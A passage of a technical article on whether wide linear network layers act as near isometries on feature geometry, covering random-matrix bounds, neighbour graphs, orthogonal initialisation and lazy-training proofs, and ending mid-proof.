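# Do wide linear layers keep feature geometry fixed? Weight matrices as near isometries before and after training

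## What it means for a layer to preserve the geometry of features

A neural network represents each input, such as an image, as a list of numbers, which each layer turns into a new list. The numbers at a given layer are the input's features there. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the distances and angles between a data set's points are the layer's feature geometry. A network that learns to tell handwritten sevens from ones usually changes this geometry a good deal, moving the sevens closer to each other and further from the ones.

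Most layers first multiply their input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then apply a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Hehl, von Renesse and Weber (2025), in *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow*, attribute the reshaping of the data to the nonlinear step. Their paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, contains theorems about random and trained weights. They conclude from these theorems that wide linear networks, which have many units per layer and no nonlinear step, cannot alter feature geometry because their weight matrices are nearly isometries, maps that preserve every distance.

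This is too strong as a general statement. Whether it is true depends on which vectors are meant, how wide the layer is compared with the data, and how the network is trained. Hehl and colleagues' own theorem about trained weights concerns the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network, before the ReLU is applied, in a set-up where the weights hardly move. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) studied a purely linear network, scaled so that its hidden features can move. They found that, in the limit of infinite width, a single training step changes the geometry of every hidden layer.

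### Linear layers, singular values and isometries

A linear layer maps an input x, a vector of n numbers, to Ax + b, a vector of m numbers, where A is the weight matrix, b is a fixed shift, and m is the width of the layer. The shift moves every point by the same amount, so it doesn't affect distances, and the rest of this discussion omits it. A deep linear network is a chain of such layers, x ↦ A_L⋯A₂A₁x. The product of the matrices is itself one matrix, so depth doesn't expand what the network can compute. Depth does change how the network learns, and Bhandarkar and Hanin point out that training a deep linear network is still a nonlinear and nonconvex problem.

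Because Ax − Ay = A(x − y), asking what a layer does to distances is the same as asking what it does to the lengths of difference vectors. The singular values of A answer that. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, characterises the extreme ones as the tightest constants for which

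s_min ‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖ ≤ s_max ‖x‖ for every x.

No distance can grow by more than the factor s_max or shrink by more than the factor s_min.

A is an isometry when all its singular values equal 1. An equivalent condition that is easier to check is AᵀA = I, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. This means that the columns of A all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The condition is equivalent because the squared length of Ax is xᵀAᵀAx, which equals xᵀx for every x exactly when AᵀA = I. Qi, You and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition*, define an isometry as a map that preserves inner products. For linear maps, this is equivalent to preserving lengths, since 4⟨x, y⟩ = ‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖². So an isometry preserves angles as well as distances. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't be an isometry on its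 whole input space, because it must send some nonzero vector to zero.

Real weight matrices are at best near isometries, meaning that they change distances by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε on some stated set of vectors. Some papers bound squared distances instead, which roughly doubles ε when it is small. The test with AᵀA also works approximately. Vershynin shows that if AᵀA − I maps every unit vector to a vector of length at most δ, for some δ below 1, then every singular value of A lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Conversely, if every singular value lies in that range, AᵀA − I maps every unit vector to a vector of length at most 3δ.

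### Why the weights carry a factor 1/√m

Training starts from random weights. Suppose the entries of an m × n matrix W are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each coordinate of Wx then has mean 0 and variance ‖x‖², so the squared length of Wx is m‖x‖² on average. An unscaled layer of 10,000 units would therefore make every vector about a hundred times longer. Dividing by √m removes this excess, so the matrix that matters for geometry is A = W/√m.

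Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, call this property isotropy and warn against inferring much from it. It holds for every vector, but only on average, so a single draw of the weights may be arbitrarily far off. Even a layer with one unit has the property, though it maps the entire data set onto a line. Wider layers deviate less from the average. For normal weights, the squared length of Ax typically differs from its target by a fraction √(2/m), which is 14% for a layer of 100 units and 1.4% for one of 10,000.

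### Three strengths of the claim

"The layer preserves distances" can refer to a finite set of data points, to every vector in some low-dimensional subspace, or to every vector the layer could receive. These are different claims. For example, the map that sends (a, b, c) to (a, b, 0.1c) preserves all distances within the plane c = 0, but shrinks distances along the third axis by a factor of ten.

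The map is an exact isometry on the plane where c = 0, but not on the whole space, because it shrinks the third direction tenfold. The second and third claims are therefore not equivalent.

For the three data points (0, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (20, 0, 0), the map leaves the distance between the first and last at 20 and shortens the other two distances from 10.05 to 10.00, a change of half a percent. This makes it an excellent near isometry by the standard of the first claim. But the points span the plane where b = 0, and the map still shrinks one direction in that plane to a tenth of its length. That direction, (0, 0, 1), is the second point minus half of the third. Because it is a small difference between two long vectors, a tiny relative error in the long vectors becomes a 90% error in the short one. This couldn't happen if the map preserved every distance exactly. The distances among a set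 of points determine all the inner products of their differences, so a linear map that preserved those distances would be an isometry on the span of the differences. The two claims therefore differ only because the first allows an error of ε, and the difference appears along directions in which the data barely vary.

Random matrices need very different widths to satisfy the three claims. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), Ethan Epperly's thesis, gives the rates for the first two. To keep the lengths of a finite set of vectors within ε, the width must grow like the logarithm of their number divided by ε². To keep the lengths of all vectors in a subspace within ε, it must grow like the dimension of the subspace divided by ε². As a rule for the second case, Epperly and colleagues say that a random normal matrix of width m preserves lengths on an r-dimensional subspace up to a factor of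 1 ± √(r/m). They checked the underlying theory on 100 random matrices with r = 1000 and m = 2000 and found excellent agreement. At that ratio the stretch factors run from about 0.3 to 1.7, so a layer twice as wide as the data's dimension is still far from preserving lengths.

For the whole input space, r equals n, the number of inputs. Vershynin's heuristic is that "tall random matrices should act as approximate isometries", where tall means many more outputs than inputs. An image from the MNIST set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so a first layer that preserved the length of every possible difference between such images to within 10% would need around 78,400 units.

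Deeper layers cannot meet this condition. If all the hidden layers have width m, the matrices between them are m by m, so the ratio of inputs to outputs stays at 1 and the singular values spread from roughly 0 to 2 however large m becomes. But on a fixed, finite data set, the same matrices preserve geometry better as m grows. Bhandarkar and Hanin track the feature kernel, which is the table of inner products between data points at a given layer, divided by the width. Before training, this table converges at every layer to the corresponding table for the raw inputs as the width goes to infinity. A wide random hidden layer can therefore preserve the geometry of the data almost perfectly while shrinking some directions that the data don't use nearly to zero.

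All of these rates assume that the vectors are fixed before the matrix is drawn. Training adjusts the weights in response to the data, so a guarantee for random weights does not extend to trained ones without a further argument. Qi and colleagues, who build networks out of isometric layers, note that isometry at the start of training does not guarantee isometry later.

### Distances and neighbours

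The most complete measure of feature geometry is the list of all pairwise distances between data points. Hehl and colleagues use a coarser summary, the k-nearest-neighbour graph, which has one node per data point and joins two points if either is among the k closest to the other. Their theorems are about whether the layer leaves each point joined to the same points as before.

The graph can stay the same when distances change. For example, with k = 1, the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1) form two separate pairs, because each point's nearest neighbour is the one at distance 1. Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.5 or by 100 changes the distance between the pairs from 10 to 5 or to 1,000, but leaves the graph unchanged. The graph changes only when the map shrinks that coordinate to less than a tenth of its original value, because each point's nearest neighbour is then in the other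 pair. If the two pairs were two classes of images, a layer could push the classes very far apart, which is much of what we want from a classifier, without changing the graph.

A near isometry can also change the nearest-neighbour graph when a point's neighbours are at almost equal distances. If a point has neighbours at distances 1 and 1.01, a map that changes distances by 2% can swap their order. The theorems of Hehl and colleagues therefore assume a gap between the distances to each point's k-th and (k + 1)-th nearest neighbours, and limit the permitted distortion according to the size of that gap.

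Some changes to a layer have little or no effect on either measure. A rotation is an isometry, so it changes no distances. Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same number, so it keeps all angles, all ratios of distances and the whole neighbour graph. We can reasonably say that neither changes the geometry, and relax the condition AᵀA = I to AᵀA = cI for some positive c. The singular values then need to be close to each other but not necessarily to 1, since their overall scale is only a matter of units. A large change in the weights can therefore leave the geometry intact. For example, flipping the sign of every weight changes the weights drastically but keeps every distance exactly the same.

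### Two ways to measure how far weights move

The drift of a weight matrix is the difference between its values after training and at the start. Proofs about trained networks usually bound the drift and then use the bound to argue that the matrix remains a near isometry. Whether this argument works depends on the norm used to measure the drift, and two norms are common.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the map (a, b, c) ↦ (a, b, 0.1c), it is √(1 + 1 + 0.01), or about 1.42. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the same map, it is 1. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) notes that the two are equal for matrices of rank one, which send every vector perpendicular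 to a single input direction to zero.

The difference between the spectral and Frobenius norms matters a lot for geometry. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix that starts as an exact isometry could drift in two ways, both with Frobenius norm 1. The first drift is 0.01 times the identity. Its spectral norm is 0.01, and adding it changes no distance by more than 1%. The second has rank one, so its spectral norm is also 1, and adding it can double the length of vectors along one direction or reduce them to zero. The original matrix has Frobenius norm 100, so each drift is 1% of its size by that measure. A small spectral norm therefore guarantees that every distance is nearly preserved, but a small ratio of Frobenius norms doesn't guarantee this for any particular distance.

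Gradient descent produces the dangerous kind of drift because it changes how a layer acts on the directions its data occupy. Yang and colleagues analyze one step on a single example in a deep linear network. The update to each matrix has rank one, and the only input direction it responds to is that example's feature vector entering the layer. They also find that for hidden features to change by the same proportion at every width, the update to a square hidden matrix must have a spectral norm that stays constant as the width m grows. A rank-one update of that size has only about 1/√m of the matrix's Frobenius norm. So in a very wide layer, the typical weight can barely change while the data's features change as much as they would in a narrow layer.

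## Theorems about random weights: one layer and many

A bound on drift is useful only if the matrix preserved the geometry of the data to begin with. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, and when they are normally distributed we can calculate almost exactly how a layer changes a distance. One wide layer distorts the distances between a fixed set of points very little. With many layers, the distortion depends on the ratio of depth to width.

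### One layer and a finite set of points

In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a linear map can send any N points into a space whose dimension grows only like the logarithm of N, while changing every distance by only a small percentage. People mostly use this result, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, to compress data. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) use it in their tutorial, *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features*, to explain why multiplying data by a random matrix works so well even though the matrix isn't fitted to the data. Hehl and colleagues apply the lemma to a neural layer, and the proof is the same whether the layer has more outputs than inputs or fewer.

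Let x be a fixed vector and W an m × n matrix of independent standard normal entries. Each coordinate of Wx has mean 0 and variance ‖x‖², as before, and is normal because it is a sum of independent normal variables. The coordinates are independent of each other because each uses a different row of W.

Dividing each coordinate by ‖x‖ gives m independent standard normal variables. The sum of their squares follows the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, written χ²_m, which has mean m and variance 2m. For the scaled matrix A = W/√m, this means that

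‖Ax‖² / ‖x‖² has the same distribution as χ²_m / m.

Everything so far is exact. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the direction of x or the number of inputs, so adding inputs to a layer doesn't make it distort a given vector more.

It remains to show that χ²_m / m is rarely far from 1. Markov's inequality states that a positive random variable exceeds a number a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applying this to χ²_m directly gives a weak bound, so the proof applies it to exp(λχ²_m) instead, whose mean is (1 − 2λ)^(−m/2) for any λ between 0 and 1/2. The result is

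P(χ²_m > (1 + ε)m) ≤ (1 − 2λ)^(−m/2) · exp(−λ(1 + ε)m).

The best choice of λ is ε/(2(1 + ε)), which turns the right-hand side into ((1 + ε)e^(−ε))^(m/2). Because 1 + ε is at most exp(ε − (ε² − ε³)/2), that expression is at most exp(−m(ε² − ε³)/4). The same bound also holds for the probability that χ²_m falls below (1 − ε)m.

Now take N points. They have N(N − 1)/2 difference vectors, and each squared length can go wrong in two ways, by growing too much or by shrinking too much. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

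P(some squared distance changes by more than a fraction ε) ≤ N(N − 1) · exp(−m(ε² − ε³)/4).

The width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points, N, because N multiplies the bound while the width appears in the exponent. The argument does not depend on the dimension of the space that the points span.

### From distances to neighbours

Theorem 3.1 of Hehl and colleagues turns this into a statement about the k-nearest-neighbour graph. Let X be a finite set of |X| points. Suppose that, for every point in X, the squared distance to its k-th nearest neighbour is at most (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) times the squared distance to its (k + 1)-th. Then a random Gaussian layer leaves the graph exactly as it was, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

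m ≥ 4(log(|X|(|X| − 1)) − log δ) / (ε² − ε³).

To see why, let y be one of the k points nearest to x, and let z be a point outside that group. If no squared distance changes by more than a fraction ε, then

‖Ax − Ay‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ (1 − ε)‖x − z‖² ≤ ‖Ax − Az‖².

The middle step is the assumption about the gap. So no outsider can overtake a neighbour.

For 50 points, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, log(50 × 49) is 7.80 and −log δ is 3.00, so the required width is 4 × 10.80/0.009, or about 4,800 units. For 1,000 points it is about 7,500, so twenty times as many points require only 56% more units. For 60,000 points, the size of the MNIST training set, it is about 11,100. Halving ε to 0.05 has a much larger effect, raising the required width for 50 points from 4,800 to about 18,200.

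These widths are sufficient but not necessary. Using exact chi-squared probabilities instead of the exponential bound lowers the 4,800 to about 3,400. The union bound is looser still, because it adds the failure probabilities of 1,225 pairs as if no two pairs ever failed together. Hehl and colleagues found that smaller widths than the guaranteed ones were enough in their simulations of random linear networks, and they attribute this to the union bound.

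The assumption about the gap is a more serious problem. With ε = 0.1, each point's (k + 1)-th neighbour must be at least 10.6% further away than its k-th, and a single point where these two are nearly tied makes the theorem inapplicable. We can estimate how often real data satisfy this by treating the points as independent uniform draws from a d-dimensional region and ignoring edge effects. A point's k nearest neighbours are then uniformly distributed in the ball whose radius is the distance to the (k + 1)-th. The probability that all k lie within a fraction q of that radius is q^(kd). The gap assumption requires q = √((1 − ε)/(1 + ε)), which is 0.905 when ε = 0.1.

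Hehl and colleagues ran their simulations on 50 points in a three-dimensional ball with k = 5. In that setting, the probability that a point has the gap at ε = 0.1 is 0.905^15, or about 22%. About 39 of the 50 points would therefore lack the gap on average, and the figure of 4,800 units would not apply. To reduce the expected number of points without the gap to one, ε has to be about 1/(kd|X|), which is 1/750 here. The theorem then requires about 24 million units. For 1,000 points in the same ball, it requires about 15 billion.

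So the width grows with the logarithm of the number of points only if ε can stay fixed as the data set grows. If the new points come from the same region as the old ones, the gaps shrink, and the width required for the guarantee grows a little faster than the square of the number of points. Hehl and colleagues justify neighbour graphs by noting that they capture the geometry of the underlying data when the samples are dense enough, but dense samples violate the assumption of a fixed ε. Their companion theorem, on graphs that join all pairs closer than a fixed radius r, has a similar weakness because it requires that no distance fall very close to r.

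With probability 95%, a layer of 4,800 units still keeps all 1,225 distances within about 5% of their original values, regardless of the gap, and can swap only neighbours that were already at nearly equal distances. Keeping the graph identical requires far more units. For most purposes, the guarantee about distances is more useful than the one about the graph.

### Tall layers and square layers

The union bound can't cover every unit vector, because there are infinitely many. The standard remedy is a net, a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within distance η of one of them. Vershynin shows that a net in n dimensions needs at most (1 + 2/η)^n vectors, which is 5^n for η = 1/2, and that the largest stretch over all unit vectors is at most 1/(1 − η) times the largest stretch over the net. The width required by the union bound grows with the logarithm of the number of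 vectors, and the logarithm of 5^n is about 1.6n, so a guarantee for the whole space needs a width proportional to n.

For normal weights the constants are known precisely. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) gives a theorem that it credits to Gordon: for an m × n matrix of standard normal entries, with m at least n, the expected values of the smallest and largest singular values both lie between √m − √n and √m + √n. Dividing by √m gives the earlier rule for subspaces, applied to the whole input space: the singular values of the scaled matrix A run from about

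1 − √(n/m) to 1 + √(n/m).

Vershynin also states the Bai-Yin law, by which the extreme singular values approach these two limits as the matrix grows with its proportions fixed. For a broad class of non-normal distributions, he obtains limits of the same form with √n replaced by C√n, where C is an unspecified constant. The lower limit is then informative only if m is larger than C²n.

For square layers, where the limits are 0 and 2 at any width, the full distribution of the singular values is known too. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives a formula for the singular value distribution of a product of L square Gaussian matrices in the limit of large width. For L = 1 it reduces to a quarter of an ellipse, with density √(4 − s²)/π for s between 0 and 2. Only about 11% of the singular values lie within 10% of 1,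 and about 6% are below 0.1. A square layer therefore shrinks about 64 perpendicular directions by a factor of ten or more if it has 1,000 units, and about 640 if it has 10,000.

It may seem strange that such a matrix can preserve the length of a given vector almost perfectly. Let v_1, …, v_n be the perpendicular input directions that belong to the singular values s_1, …, s_n. For a unit vector x,

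‖Ax‖² = s_1²⟨x, v_1⟩² + … + s_n²⟨x, v_n⟩².

The directions v_i are random and independent of x, so each squared component ⟨x, v_i⟩² is about 1/n on average. The sum is then close to the plain average of the squared singular values, which is 1. The stretching and shrinking cancel because x has a little of its length in every direction. They don't cancel for a vector that lines up with only a few of the v_i. Such vectors always exist, and anyone who has seen the matrix can find one, but a vector fixed before the matrix is drawn is extremely unlikely to be one of them.

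### Many layers

Theorem A.7 of Hehl and colleagues extends their result on neighbour graphs to L layers, the first of size m × n and the others m × m. Each layer's weights are drawn independently of the previous layers, so the output of those layers can be treated as a fixed set of points and the single-layer bound applies again. The probability of success is at least the single-layer bound raised to the power L. The required gap also grows with L, because the squared distance to the k-th neighbour must be at most ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^L times the squared distance to the (k + 1)-th.

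With ε = 0.1 and ten layers, each point's (k + 1)-th neighbour must be 2.7 times as far away as its k-th. With a hundred layers it must be about 23,000 times as far away, which no ordinary data set will satisfy. We can instead keep the required gap at 10.6% by reducing ε to about 0.1/L for L layers. The width needed for the guarantee with 50 points then rises from 4,800 for one layer to about 530,000 for ten layers and 61 million for a hundred.

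This growth, roughly with the square of the depth, is an artefact of the proof, because the theorem covers the case where every layer makes the largest permitted error in the same direction. Errors in a random network are as likely to cancel as to add, and following a single vector through the layers shows how much difference this makes.

Each layer multiplies the squared length of its input vector by a new draw of χ²_m / m that doesn't depend on the vector. After L layers, the squared length of x has therefore been multiplied by a factor R, the product of L independent draws. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) and *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) both start from this identity.

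Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write one draw as 1 + u, where u has mean 0 and variance 2/m. When m is large, u is small and log(1 + u) is close to u − u²/2. The logarithm of one draw therefore has mean of about −1/m and variance of about 2/m. Adding up L independent layers gives

log R ≈ normal, with mean −L/m and variance 2L/m.

Hanin and Nica prove that this approximation becomes exact as depth and width go to infinity in a fixed ratio. They also show that non-normal weights lead to the same limit, apart from a small correction in the first layer, if their distribution is symmetric around zero, has finite moments and gives no single value a positive probability.

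For 100 layers of 1,000 units each, the logarithm of R has mean −0.1 and variance 0.2, so its standard deviation is 0.45. The length of a given vector (the square root of R) typically ends up between 0.76 and 1.19 times its original value, whereas a single layer of the same width would keep it between about 0.98 and 1.02. The average of R is still exactly 1, since each factor has mean 1, but the typical vector shrinks a little, and a minority of vectors that grow a lot keep the average at 1.

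Scaling every vector by the same factor would preserve the geometry. A random linear network scales parallel vectors equally because it is linear, but it scales two perpendicular difference vectors by nearly independent factors. The logarithm of the ratio between their squared lengths therefore has variance of about 4L/m, or 0.4 in this example, so two distances that were equal at the input typically differ by a factor of about 1.4 at the output. These figures are estimates, because Hanin and Nica's theorem covers one vector at a time and not the joint behaviour of several. They still suggest that a random linear network whose depth is a tenth of its width noticeably changes feature geometry before any training.

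By the same approximation, a 100-layer network would need about 330,000 units per layer to preserve the distances among 50 points as accurately as a single layer of 4,800 units is guaranteed to. This is far below the 61 million of Theorem A.7, and the required width grows in proportion to depth rather than to its square.

Du and Hu prove a rigorous version. If m is greater than a constant times L, the length of a fixed vector stays between 0.9 and 1.1 times its original value, except with a probability that falls exponentially in m/L. They then use a net to extend this from one vector to the span of the data. For data that span r dimensions, they need a width of at least a constant times L × r, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that is larger when the data vary much less in some directions than in others. The largest singular value of the data matrix then grows by at most 20% between the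 input and any hidden layer, and the smallest shrinks by at most 20%. Proofs about deep linear networks still use this method. For example, a lemma on Gaussian starting weights in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) applies chi-squared concentration one layer at a time, then takes a union bound over the layers.

For vectors outside the span of the data, Du and Hu prove only that the product of the hidden matrices stretches no vector by more than a constant times √L. They give no lower bound, and the formula of Pennington and colleagues shows that no useful one exists. The table compares the product's effect on a fixed vector, using the normal approximation at width 1,000, with the singular values of the whole product in the limit of large width.

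| Square Gaussian layers | Typical range for the length of a fixed vector | Largest singular value | Median singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 5.3 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.76 to 1.19 | 16.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

After 100 layers, half of the singular directions have shrunk by a factor of about 10^15 or more, while an ordinary fixed vector has changed in length by perhaps a fifth. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already seen this pattern numerically in products of 1,000 by 1,000 Gaussian matrices, averaging over 500 products at each depth. Most singular values became extremely small while a few became very large. They describe the product as preserving the length of a typical vector "in a highly anisotropic manner", because it amplifies the vector's components along a few directions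 and suppresses the rest.

The two kinds of result agree. Pennington and colleagues find that the squared singular values of the product have mean 1 and variance L. The product scales a fixed vector's squared length by a randomly weighted average of these values, as in the formula for ‖Ax‖² above. The variance of such an average is about 2/m times the variance of the values, which gives 2L/m again. In effect, the average runs over only about m/(L + 1) directions. For 100 layers of 1,000 units that is about ten, so such a network can't preserve the geometry of a data set that varies substantially in more than about ten dimensions. This agrees with Du and Hu's requirement that the width exceed a multiple of L × r.

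The order in which depth and width become large also matters. Hanin and Nica point out that for a fixed depth, log R goes to 0 as the width goes to infinity, so the length of the vector is preserved in the limit. For a fixed width, log R divided by the depth converges to the average logarithm of a single factor, which is about −1/m. Because this average is negative, the length of the vector decays exponentially with depth. A width of 10,000, for example, is large enough to preserve length through five layers but far too small for 100,000. Any claim that wide deep linear networks preserve geometry at initialisation should therefore be about the ratio L/m.

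### Orthogonal weights

All of these errors come from the randomness of the singular values. This randomness is easy to remove by drawing random orthogonal weight matrices instead of drawing each weight independently. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, and all its singular values equal 1. The product of two orthogonal matrices P and Q is also orthogonal, since (PQ)ᵀ(PQ) = QᵀPᵀPQ = QᵀQ = I. A linear network with orthogonal weights is therefore an exact isometry at any depth and width. It preserves the length of every vector, even one chosen with knowledge of the weights, and it leaves the neighbour graph of every data set unchanged, with no condition on gaps and no probability of failure.

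Saxe and colleagues proposed these weights to speed up the training of deep linear networks, and they introduced the term dynamical isometry for the property behind the speed-up. During training, error signals travel backwards through the transpose of the network's input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The transpose has the same singular values as the Jacobian. Saxe and colleagues defined dynamical isometry as having as many of these singular values as possible within a small range around some constant. Pennington and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which all of them are close to 1.

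In a linear network the Jacobian is simply the product A_L⋯A_1. Dynamical isometry at initialisation then means that the network as a whole is a near isometry on its entire input space, which is the strongest form of the claim about feature geometry. Orthogonal weights satisfy it exactly. Gaussian weights of the usual scale don't satisfy it even for one square layer, and they get worse with depth, although they preserve squared length on average. (Adding ReLUs destroys the property for orthogonal weights as well, as Pennington and colleagues show.)

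The layers of real networks are rarely all the same size. A first layer with more units than inputs can still be an exact isometry, but a classifier with ten outputs must discard some directions at some layer.

Day, Kahn and Roberts (2025), in *Feature learning and generalization in deep networks with orthogonal weights*, compare Gaussian and orthogonal weights through the correlations between units. They take the squares of two different units' values in layer ℓ of a linear network of width n, and compute their covariance across random draws of the weights, divided by the square of their mean. For Gaussian weights the result is about 2(ℓ − 1)/n, which grows with depth because all units in a layer share the error in length from earlier layers. For orthogonal weights it is −2/(n + 2) at every depth. It is negative because the vector's total squared length is fixed, so if one unit's value is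 large, the others must be slightly smaller. Summed over all pairs of units, these negative covariances exactly cancel the summed variances of the individual units.

The same paper shows that in a wide layer, the entries of a random orthogonal matrix have almost the same statistics as independent normal entries of the same variance, with fourth moments that agree up to corrections of order 1/n. Yet the singular values of the orthogonal matrix are all 1, while those of the matrix with independent entries are spread from 0 to 2. The difference comes from tiny correlations between the orthogonal matrix's entries, which add up over the n terms in each inner product of two columns. Telling whether a layer is close to an isometry therefore requires computing its singular values, not just plotting a histogram of its weights.

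## Theorems about trained weights: when wide linear networks stay near their starting point

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss argument doesn't cover trained weights, because training adjusts them to the data. Theorems about trained networks instead bound how far the weights move from their initial values. In some wide networks, the spectral norm of this change is provably too small to change distances much.

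### The lazy regime

Consider a two-layer linear network with a single output,

f(x) = a·(Wx)/√m,

where W is an m × n matrix of standard normal entries and a is a list of m output weights, each fixed at +1 or −1. This network computes f(x) = w·x with w = Wᵀa/√m. Suppose gradient descent trains W on the squared error. Each training input xᵢ contributes a multiple of the matrix axᵢᵀ to the update, so the total drift always has the form avᵀ/√m, where v is some combination of the training inputs. Because a has squared length m, this drift changes w by exactly v.

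So v is the correction to w required to fit the data, and its typical size does not depend on the width. The drift has rank one, and its Frobenius and spectral norms both equal ‖v‖. Spread over m rows, this is a change of only ‖v‖/√m per unit. In the scaled matrix A, the drift has spectral norm ‖v‖/√m. If ‖v‖ = 2, training changes distances by at most about 6% at width 1,000 and 2% at width 10,000.

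A wide network can learn while its features stay almost still because training only has to change their component along a. The output is the inner product of the hidden features with a, which has length √m, so a small change in that component can change the output substantially. At the start, the features of an input are almost perpendicular to a, with only about 1/√m of their length along it. Training shifts every unit slightly in the direction that moves the output toward its target, and the effects of these m small shifts add up.

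Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training. Their definition is that the network keeps acting like its linearisation, the first-order approximation around the initial weights, until training stops. Let h be the network's initial outputs, y the targets, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For the squared error, training is lazy if

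‖h − y‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

is much smaller than 1. For the network above, with both layers trained on a single input of length 1, this quantity is about |h − y|/(2√m), or 0.005 for an error of 1 at width 10,000. If we divide the output by m instead of √m, it is about |h − y|/2 at every width. Chizat and colleagues therefore attribute laziness to the scale of the model and not to width as such. The theorems that keep geometry fixed all use a scaling of the 1/√m kind. Chizat and colleagues also found that standard convolutional networks performed worse when trained lazily, so we shouldn't assume that practical networks work this way.

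For deeper networks, the standard description comes from *Neural Tangent Kernel* by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018). For each pair of inputs x and x′, the kernel is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stays constant over any fixed training time. The proof covers smooth activation functions with a bounded second derivative, which includes the linear case of no activation function. In a deep linear network the kernel is a sum over layers, and each layer's term contains the inner products between the features that enter that layer, so feature geometry is part of the kernel. Jacot and colleagues add that the change in each unit shrinks with width while the collective change remains significant, as in the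 two-layer example.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the whole network follows its linearisation in the infinite-width limit. They also found excellent agreement at practical sizes, but the theory is exact only at infinite width and doesn't give the width needed for a good approximation.

### A proof by induction

Du and Hu answered that question for deep linear networks that start from Gaussian weights. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, adapted the proof to orthogonal weights, where it is cleaner. Both study the network

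f(x) = W_L⋯W₁x / √(m^(L−1) d_y),

which has L layers, hidden layers of width m and d_y outputs. The loss ℓ is half the sum of squared errors over the training set. At each step, gradient descent updates all L matrices using all the training data, with step size η. The remaining symbols are:

- X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and r is its rank, the dimension of the space they span.
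- ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of X, σ_min(X) is the smallest nonzero one, and κ is the square of their ratio.
- r̃ = ‖X‖_F²/‖X‖² is the stable rank of X, which is never more than r.
- W* is the linear map that fits the training data best, and ‖W*‖ is its spectral norm.
- B is an upper bound on the initial loss that holds with probability 1 − δ. It equals a constant times (1 + log(r/δ)/d_y + ‖W*‖²)‖X‖_F².
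- W_{j:i} is the product W_j⋯W_i of consecutive layers.

Du and Hu show that we can assume without loss of generality that W* fits the data exactly.

The orthogonal starting weights satisfy WᵢᵀWᵢ = mI for every layer except the last, which satisfies W_LW_Lᵀ = mI. Any product of q consecutive layers, except the full product W_{L:1}, then has all its singular values equal to m^(q/2), its isometric scale. The full product is an exception because the last layer keeps only d_y of the m hidden directions, and the inputs may not fill those directions evenly.

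Hu and colleagues prove that three bounds hold together at every step t:

1. The loss is at most (1 − ηLσ²_min(X)/(2d_y))^t · B.
2. Every partial product except the full one has all its singular values between 0.9 and 1.1 times its isometric scale.
3. No layer has drifted by more than R in Frobenius norm, where R = 8√(B·d_y)‖X‖ / (Lσ²_min(X)).

All three hold at step 0. Suppose that they have held up to step t. The gradient of the loss with respect to layer i is

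W_{L:i+1}ᵀ (F − Y) (W_{i−1:1}X)ᵀ / √(m^(L−1) d_y),

where F is the matrix of current outputs and Y the matrix of targets. The Frobenius norm of F − Y is √(2ℓ). By the bound on singular values, the two partial products have spectral norms of at most 1.1m^((L−i)/2) and 1.1m^((i−1)/2), and these powers of m exactly cancel the one in the denominator. The gradient's Frobenius norm is therefore at most 2√(ℓ/d_y)‖X‖, whatever the width.

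The loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, so these gradient bounds form a geometric series. Its sum times the step size is at most R, which gives the bound on drift at step t + 1. The step size cancels because halving it doubles the number of steps.

Now write each matrix as its starting value plus its drift and expand a product of layers. The leading term is the product of the starting matrices, which is exactly at its isometric scale. Relative to that scale, all the other terms together have spectral norm at most

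(1 + R/√m)^L − 1.

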